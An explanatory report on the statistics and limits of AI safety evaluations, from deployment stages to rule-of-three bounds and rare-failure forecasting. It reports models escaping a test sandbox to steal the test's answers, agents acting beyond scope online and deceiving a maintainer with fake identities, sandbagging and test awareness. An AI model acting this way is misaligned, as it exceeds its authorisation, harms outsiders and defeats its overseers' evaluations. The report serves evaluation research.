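# How early in deployment can evaluations of AI systems detect risks?

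## What counts as detecting a risk early?

General-purpose AI models power chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Their developers, along with some government institutes and independent organisations, test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. In these tests, called evaluations, someone chooses the questions or sets up the task, then examines what the system does. The other source of evidence is monitoring, in which people or automated tools watch a system for problems during training or real use.

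The result of an evaluation depends on what the testers could observe when they ran it. A model that passes in March has been tested only with the prompts, tools and safeguards in use then, and usually before most of its eventual users have tried it. Some risks show up under those conditions, but others can be observed only after a great deal of use, or once the model reaches a kind of user nobody had anticipated.

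### Who can observe what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides model development into steps that overlap in practice. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine it for its purpose, alternating between training and tests until it meets their specification. Developers save versions of the model at particular points in training, called checkpoints, which testers can run long before the model is finished.

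Until recently, almost nobody outside the developer could examine this stage. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms, which give the assessors access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi thinks these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

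The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's staff use the model for practical work, sometimes for months and sometimes with no release to follow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Internal use produces evidence that no test can, such as long agent runs on real code. But the users are employees of an AI company, with employees' habits and mostly good intentions. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders learn little about this stage.

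In a limited release, a restricted group of outside users gets the model before everyone else. Independent evaluators tend to get access late and for a short time. They often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but received four. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Rising computing costs limit the testers further, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports.

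General release exposes a system to many more people. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when Bengio and colleagues wrote. The developer can study conversations across users, each user sees only their own, and everyone else depends on what the developer and users choose to disclose.

Developers may also publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers, so that anyone can download and run it. Some do this on the day of general release, and others never do. Publishing the weights lets independent researchers study the model's internal workings, but the developer cannot see how people use copies that run on other people's machines.

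| Stage | Who can observe | Evidence by then | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's researchers; a few embedded assessors | Tests of checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour | The finished model, its final safeguards, its users |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff | Real work tasks, long agent runs, monitoring logs | Ordinary users and hostile ones |
| Limited release | The developer, selected users, some outside evaluators | First outside use, with safeguards on | Enough use to show rare failures |
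| General release | The developer; users, each in part | Large-scale traffic, complaints, incident reports | For outsiders, the traffic itself |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can test; nobody sees all the use | Independent study, modified copies | A central record of use |

### Four questions

Testers studying hacking, for example, can ask whether a model is able to break into a server when instructed to, or whether it does so unprompted when an assigned task turns out to be difficult. They can also ask in what share of real sessions it will break in unprompted, and whether the isolated environment, filters and monitors will stop it. People use the word "evaluation" for all four, but answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

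*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Capability evaluations measure the first. Testers try hard to bring an ability out, often using a version of the model without trained refusals, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Propensity evaluations look at what the model does without being pushed. Capability has had most of the attention. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a mathematical model for measuring propensities as well, and tests it on four, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently on tasks, in a predictable way, so two models with the same capability scores may carry different risks.

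The third question concerns prevalence, the share of real interactions in which a behaviour occurs. The fourth concerns safeguards, and answering it requires comparing results with and without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test for dangerous capabilities before they add safeguards and then test whether the safeguards work. It found that most companies reported only one of the two. A good result with safeguards on doesn't show whether the model would be harmless without them, which matters if someone later finds a way around them.

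Testers can often answer the capability question long before the prevalence question. One documented success is enough to show that a model can do something, and testers can get it by writing their own prompts for a checkpoint in a laboratory. Prevalence is the share of real interactions in which the behaviour occurs, and before release there are no real interactions to count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) gives three reasons why most pre-release evaluations reveal little about prevalence: they cover too few situations, the situations are unrepresentative, and models can generally recognise them as tests. The paper's remedy, deployment simulation, runs the unreleased model on real conversations from an earlier period of use and measures prevalence across those.

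Early evaluations are better at finding risks than at ruling them out. Testers may fail to elicit an ability because their attempt was weak, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Abilities also grow after the test when developers train the model further or give it better tools, and propensities can shift between a checkpoint and the released model. Evaluators can test safeguards only after developers have built them, and attackers keep inventing new approaches after those tests.

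### The evaluation gap

Performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Test scores often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, and tests can also miss dangerous abilities.

They trace the gap to three weaknesses. Many benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model may use a shortcut to answer multiple-choice questions, or may have seen the questions in training. In experiments, some models have also underperformed during evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging.

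Second, a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves with users. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. That seems slightly too strong for this case, because the researchers found the errors by experiment, even though the standard benchmarks missed them. Better support comes from a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

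The third weakness is that testers cannot think of everything. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past some models' safety training. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for any list of tests to cover.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) writes the gap as a difference and divides it up:

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

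Here $R_B(f)$ is the performance of model $f$ on the benchmark, $R_D(f)$ is its performance in deployment, and each $\Gamma_a$ is the part of the difference that comes from one assumption behind the benchmark. One such assumption is that patients describe their symptoms the way exam questions do. The sum is only approximate, because the size of each part depends on the order in which the assumptions are dropped. Nobody knows $R_D(f)$ before release, so nobody can calculate the difference then, but testers can rank the assumptions and check the most important ones in stages, before patients depend on them.

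The assumption that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested has become harder to defend since about 2025. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. An OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR wrote that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models when they believe they are unobserved.

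Test results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they do not do it to further some very long-term goal. He also said that it is very difficult to learn much from results about behavior outside the specific settings of the test, which limits how far the evidence about cheating can be generalized.

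### One failure in 100,000 conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer in one of every 100,000 conversations. The prevalence of such answers is 0.001%. Exposure is the amount of use a system has had, measured here in conversations. It may be measured in runs or hours for agents, and is measured in miles for self-driving cars.

If a model fails in one of every 100,000 conversations, a pre-release test of 1,000 realistic conversations would produce an average of 0.01 failures. The test would almost always find none, as it would for a model that never fails. A limited release with 20,000 conversations would produce an average of 0.2 failures. After general release, with a million conversations a day, there would be about ten failures a day, the first probably within hours.

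Detection delay is the time or exposure between that first failure and the point when someone able to act recognizes the problem. Suppose one affected user in a hundred complains, and the developer's staff see a pattern at the third complaint. On average this takes 300 failures, or 30 days and 30 million conversations. If automated monitoring instead flagged half of the failures, at the same prevalence, and staff read the flags promptly, the third flag would come after about six failures, within the first day.

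Prevalence also doesn't show how a failure arises. One model might give the harmful answer every time it is asked a single rare question, while another might have the same tiny chance of giving it in response to any question. Elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed prompt produces the behaviour each time testers sample the model, distinguishes these cases. It is 100% for the rare question in the first model and 0.001% for any question in the second. An imaginative tester could find the first fault in an afternoon, but finding the second requires a large number of samples.

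### Early enough for what?

In the strictest sense, detecting a risk early means detecting it before it causes any harm. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. Because the model was not released, its faults could not reach the public through ordinary use.

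AI models can, however, cause harm before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before release is a habit from consumer products, where the buyer bears most of the risk. A thief can steal an unreleased model, an employee can misuse it, and an agent can pursue an unintended goal inside the company, so METR wanted tests for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest. An evaluation has since revealed this kind of danger by causing harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and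 a more capable unreleased model.

A looser standard is detection before harm becomes widespread. OpenAI followed this idea in 2019 when it released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it released a family of models one after another so that people could assess the effects after each stage, and published the full weights once it had seen no significant misuse. It instead offered the next model, GPT-3, through an online service, where it could still adjust access if harmful uses appeared. Whether the chatbot in the example meets this standard depends on how it is monitored. Discovery after six failures is early, and discovery after 300 may still be early if the alternative is 3,650 in a year, although it comes too late for the first 300 people.

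The third standard is detection before irreversible harm, so it matters which steps a developer can reverse. Withdrawing a model from its online service stops misuse by customers, and ending internal use stops misuse by staff. METR points out that training is harder to reverse, because the weights can still be stolen even if nobody uses them. Some harms also leave no time to react once they start. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm one of its five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks in advance. For a risk of that kind, detection after the first event is too late, and the useful evidence has to come from capability and safeguard tests, even if they predict prevalence poorly.

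Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a step that nobody can undo. Hosting sites can take the model down, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues observe, cannot make anyone adopt it.

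## How many observations without a failure does it take to rule out a rare risk?

A run of trials without a failure can rule out failure rates above some level, but it cannot show that a system never fails. That level falls as the number of trials grows.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that a system fails in one trial. A trial may be a conversation, a single answer or an agent run. Assume for now that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on any other. Each trial is clean with probability $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ trials all miss the failure is

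$$(1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of 1%, 300 trials would all be clean only 4.9% of the time. A tester who does get 300 clean trials therefore has fairly good grounds for thinking that the rate is below 1%. To find the limit for any $n$, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three: after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, a tester who follows this procedure will wrongly rule it out at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound.

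In the classic 1983 article on this question, Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). Doctors face this problem whenever a small drug trial produces no serious side effects.

The table gives the exact bound and the chance that the trials would reveal each of two failures. One is the failure in 100,000 conversations from the chatbot example, and the other is a hundred times rarer.

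| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 1 million conversations a day | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 101 | 9,900 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 3,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,340 | 300 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,400 | 30 | 63% | 1% |
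| 1 million | 1 in 334,000 | 3 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.34 million | 0.3 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Stricter standards of proof raise the bound a little. For 99% confidence, it is about $4.6/n$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact Clopper-Pearson binomial interval, which is two-sided and divides the permitted error between a lower and an upper limit. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is then about $3.7/n$ if no failures are observed. The number of trials matters far more than any of these choices. A developer can also start with the risk it wants to rule out and calculate how large a limited release needs to be. Some statistical methods can assess risks below the bound, but they require further assumptions.

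### Common failures and very rare ones

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

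A failure in 10 of 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%. If runs are independent, about 35 of them would have a 95% chance of revealing a failure that common. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, testing a million conversations would have only a 9.5% chance of revealing it, and testers would need about 30 million to reach 95%.

The 8.2% is an average over models that behaved very differently. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. At those rates, 13 runs would probably have been enough to see a failure from Mythos 5, but it would have taken about 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no failures in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. Nine runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 28% on a model's failure rate. The exercise therefore gives little reason to think that those five are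 safer than Mythos 5, which failed in 21% of its runs.

The rates also come from unusual conditions. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt made it appear to the agent that the task could be solved only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

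*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how strongly a test with no failures favors one possible failure rate over another twice as high. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, a result with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. It is almost equally likely at 1 in 200,000 as at 1 in 100,000, so it gives the tester almost no evidence about which of those rates is correct.

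A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on the failure rates being compared. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.5, a larger shift than a clean result would produce towards the lower rate. If they are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about five. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

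### Will the next trials be clean too?

Someone about to release a model may want to know the chance that it will get through its first month without a failure. Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian statistics can give that probability, provided that the tester first states a prior, which is how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

The simplest prior is uniform, with every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

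$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m$ equals $n$, this is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or just over a half. So after 1,000 clean conversations, there is only about an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean, and a 0.1% chance that the first million will all be clean.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for hours of operation, writing about computers in airliners, railways and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An engineer with no prior knowledge of a system must watch it run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to have an even chance that it will run for another billion. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 114 years.

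Finding and fixing faults does not remove the difficulty. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure increased about 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time increased almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early. The remaining faults are rare, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired system. Retraining a model after a bad result creates the same problem, because the old version's trials without failures are no longer direct evidence about the new version.

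### What prior evidence can add

A uniform prior is unrealistically pessimistic for most systems. Before the test, it assigns a 99.9% probability to a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, which few people would believe of a model whose close predecessors had behaved well. Littlewood and Strigini accept that their prior of ignorance is unrealistic and consider what happens when the engineer starts with a better opinion of the system.

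In one example, a system needs a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but engineers can test it for only a thousand. One prior that leads to this result already gives the system a 45.8% chance before the test. A thousand hours without a failure raises that to 50%, so the argument for the system's safety depends mostly on the prior.

Engineers can support a prior with several kinds of evidence. Combining them helps, but in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis it does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. One kind is a company's record with similar products. With no other information, ten successes in ten products give a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will succeed, and this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones in every way that matters. Independent teams can also build several versions of a program so that one corrects another's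 errors, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

They recommend, among other things, designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. Under UK guidance for the nuclear industry, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants would need separate safety mechanisms to reach a lower overall risk.

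Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought the argument held, though they denied ever having set a universal numerical limit. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They wrote that with enough simulated trials, the main doubts become whether the test set-up is sound and whether the program marks the results correctly. Similarly, a large developer of language models can generate a million test conversations, but the bound of 1 in 334,000 holds only if those conversations meet the conditions behind the formula.

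### When the trials break the formula's assumptions

These calculations assume that the observations are independent. If a tester writes 100 prompts and makes ten versions of each, and the model always treats the versions alike, 1,000 results without a failure are only as informative as 100. The upper bound is then 3% instead of 0.3%. Agent runs can also affect one another directly. In AISI's exercise, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Failures that cluster in this way are easier to miss in a small batch of runs, so the figure of 35 is probably too low.

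Evaluation awareness can completely undermine the independence of trials. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole test. Every trial then reflects the same decision, so further trials add almost no information about what the model would do elsewhere.

*Realistic prompts.* The bound applies to the mixture of prompts in the test. If a share $u$ of real use is unlike anything the testers tried, the worst case is that the system always fails there, and the bound on the overall rate becomes roughly

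$$\frac{3}{n} + u$$

If $u$ is 1%, no number of trials without a failure can bring the bound below 1%. The model is unlikely to fail in every unfamiliar situation, but ruling that out takes evidence from outside the test. The risk from deliberate misuse is even harder to bound, because an attacker can search for the prompt on which the model fails most often rather than choosing prompts at random. The failure rate on that prompt can be high even when the average is low.

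*Graders that miss failures.* Testers usually rely on another model to read thousands of answers and mark the harmful ones. A grader's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real failures that it catches. If it misses failures at random, failures appear in the results at a rate of $sp$, and the rule of three limits only that product:

$$sp \leq \frac{3}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \leq \frac{3}{sn}$$

A grader with 50% sensitivity therefore doubles the bound, to $6/n$. After 1,000 trials with no detected failures, the testers can rule out failure rates above about 0.6%, rather than 0.3%. With 10% sensitivity, the bound is 3%. A grader that never recognises some kind of failure gives no bound for that kind. In a hacking exercise, for example, a grader that checked only whether the agent had solved the puzzle would give full marks to an agent that had deceived a stranger to solve it.

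A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another. Collecting one answer to each of 1,000 randomly chosen real prompts is a good way to estimate prevalence, but it reveals very little about any single prompt. After one clean answer, the 95% upper bound on the probability that the prompt gets a harmful answer is 95%. After three clean answers it is 63%, and after 100 it is 3%. A developer who wants to know whether the model will reliably refuse a particular dangerous request has to test that request many times.

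### Asking the same question thousands of times

Several studies from 2026 did this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They first collected one answer per request, with the model choosing the most probable word at each step. They then collected 10,000 answers per request, with the model choosing words with its usual randomness, and used a trained classifier to identify the harmful ones.

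| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were tied after one answer but ten percentage points apart after 10,000. Harmless rewording of a request could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording poorly predicts the probability for another.

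If the classifier wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even for a model that never gave any. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least on its answers, but they could still account for some of the requests with only one or two harmful answers.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories of risk. It compared ordinary benchmark practice, with three answers per prompt, to repeated sampling, with 100 answers per prompt. Both used the same setting, which keeps randomness to a minimum. With three answers, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100, every model failed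 at least once on more prompts, and failures appeared in many more categories.

The results also depended on what Broadwater counted as a failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma's rate works out at 5,361 failures per 100,000 answers and GPT-OSS's at 1,262, a ratio of about 4 to 1. If failures to refuse count as well, the ratio is 11 to 1. If gibberish counts too, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1, because GPT-OSS produced it fairly often. A bound on the failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which failures it covers.

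Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That may be enough for models that fail several times in a hundred answers, but 50 answers have only a 0.5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. He also warns that a model's repeated answers may be correlated, for instance because of the servers it runs on, which would make his margins of error too narrow. And 9,000 answers to 90 prompts are still evidence about only those 90 prompts.

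How often a model fails can also depend on its sampling settings. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two levels of randomness, and saw no harmful answers at the lower level and four at the higher level. Finding no failures at one setting therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate of a service that runs at another.

### Agents whose harm takes many steps

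Some of the most serious risks involve long tasks, such as an agent setting up its own servers and getting money to run them. Current agents may almost never complete such a task from start to finish. Testers can instead divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and see whether it reaches the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a preprint dated 30 October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues work out what follows if the agent fails every one of these tests.

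The method can rule out smaller probabilities than testing the whole task because it multiplies the chances of success at each milestone. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and its chance of success is the same at all four. The 40 failures rule out, with 97.5% confidence, any chance above 8.8% per milestone. If the agent must pass all four in a row, its probability of completing the task is then at most 0.006%, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would only rule out probabilities above 8.8%.

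An agent in the real world can keep trying, however, and its chances depend on what it loses when it fails. Let $B$ be the number of attempts it can make, counting every attempt at a milestone separately, let $k$ be the number of milestones, and let $p$ be the small chance of passing each one. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, which the paper calls full reset, the probability of completing the task is approximately

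$$Bp^k$$

because the agent has about $B$ chances to begin an unbroken run of $k$ successes. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, or full retention, the probability is approximately

$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

because its $k$ successes can be spread over any of the attempts. With four milestones, a 0.1% chance at each and 100 attempts, full reset gives a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. Full retention gives about 4 in a million, some 40,000 times as high. Checkpoints that save progress only at certain milestones produce results in between.

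Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to results from 2024, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". They calculate how many attempts an agent could make before these results were no longer enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task was 1% or less. Under full reset, the limit is 169 attempts by a formula, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. Under full retention, it is 10, and the possible risk rises quickly after that. An agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone, which the results don't rule out, would complete the task within 100 attempts 98% of the time under full retention. The same results are therefore compatible with a negligible risk or near-certain success, depending on whether the agent can save its work.

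The paper proves an upper bound on the risk for any number of attempts and any arrangement of checkpoints, and gives the number of failed test attempts needed to establish that bound. For four milestones, a million attempts by the agent and a target risk of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 1,200 failed test attempts under full reset and 16 million under full retention. When successes are rare, the plan that needs the fewest tests divides them equally among the milestones in stretches the agent is still unlikely to complete. Testers can nearly ignore stretches so short that the agent would almost certainly complete them in that many attempts.

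The proof assumes that the agent passes the milestones in order, without skipping any or finding another route, and that a failure erases as much progress as it does in the model. It also assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than it was in the test. A low average chance is not enough. Suppose that in one attempt out of a hundred the agent finds an approach that works at every milestone, and that in the other attempts it fails at all of them. With two milestones, its average chance of passing each is 1%, but its chance of passing both is also 1%, rather than the 0.01% that multiplication gives. If nothing limits how the outcomes at different milestones are linked, testing the milestones separately may be no better than testing the whole task.

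The tests don't check whether these conditions hold in deployment. An agent that reaches the third milestone on its own may have learned something along the way that an agent placed there by the testers lacks. An earlier analysis that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite found that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete the whole task. The agents in AISI's exercise also looked for routes outside the intended task, and some continued from accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, both of which the proof excludes.

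## Can a small test forecast failures it has not yet produced?

The rule of three uses only the number of failures that testers have seen. Elicitation probabilities also show how close the model came to failing on each prompt, and testers can use them to forecast the failures that a larger number of prompts would produce.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Testers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful sentence to get the exact chance that the model will write it in response to a given prompt. This takes far less computation than sampling thousands of answers to each prompt, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

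### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned elicitation probabilities into a forecasting method, which later work has tested and extended. Testers begin with a random sample of $m$ prompts from the kind of use they want to forecast. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

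$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. Next, the testers rank the prompts and estimate how rare each high score is. The $i$-th highest score gets the estimate $i/(m+1)$, so with 999 prompts, about 1 prompt in 1,000 should exceed the highest score and 1 in 100 the tenth highest. This share is the survival probability, $S$. The testers then fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

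$$\log S = a\psi + b$$

To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, they extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, $\log S$ is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues support using the Gumbel with their data and an analogy to the steady improvement of models during training, but they do not prove that elicitation scores must behave this way.

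In a made-up example, testers try 999 prompts, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line with $a = -3.32$ and $b = -14.28$.

| One prompt in … is at least this dangerous | Score | Elicitation probability | How the testers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
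| 1 million | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |

If the testers had collected one answer per prompt, they would have seen no failures 99.99% of the time. The line still predicts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will get a harmful answer one time in ten. Jones and colleagues call this probability the worst-query risk. They also forecast the share of prompts whose chance of a harmful answer exceeds a given threshold. In this example, that share is 1 in 100,000 for a threshold of 10%. Their third forecast is the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets one answer. For 100,000 prompts in this example, it is about 44%.

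On average, the model in the example fails on about 1 prompt in 175,000. A test of 999 prompts with no failures would only rule out rates above 1 in 334. The extra precision depends on the line staying straight where nobody has measured it, and small changes in the data change the forecast a lot. If the most dangerous prompt had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the line went through that point, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 10% to 1.1%.

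### How accurate were the first forecasts?

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The researchers computed the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make each forecast, then compared it with the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

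The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were that close. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

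Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it appears. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. The log-normal fit depends mostly on the many prompts that are very unlikely to produce a failure, and these were a poor guide to the worst ones.

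The researchers also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to real use. They sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether the answers contained a particular keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. This task was easier in one respect, because a prompt has to produce failures fairly often for any to appear in 100 answers.

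In another experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast which of many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts missed the true probability by an average of five percentage points. They caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does when it can respond freely.

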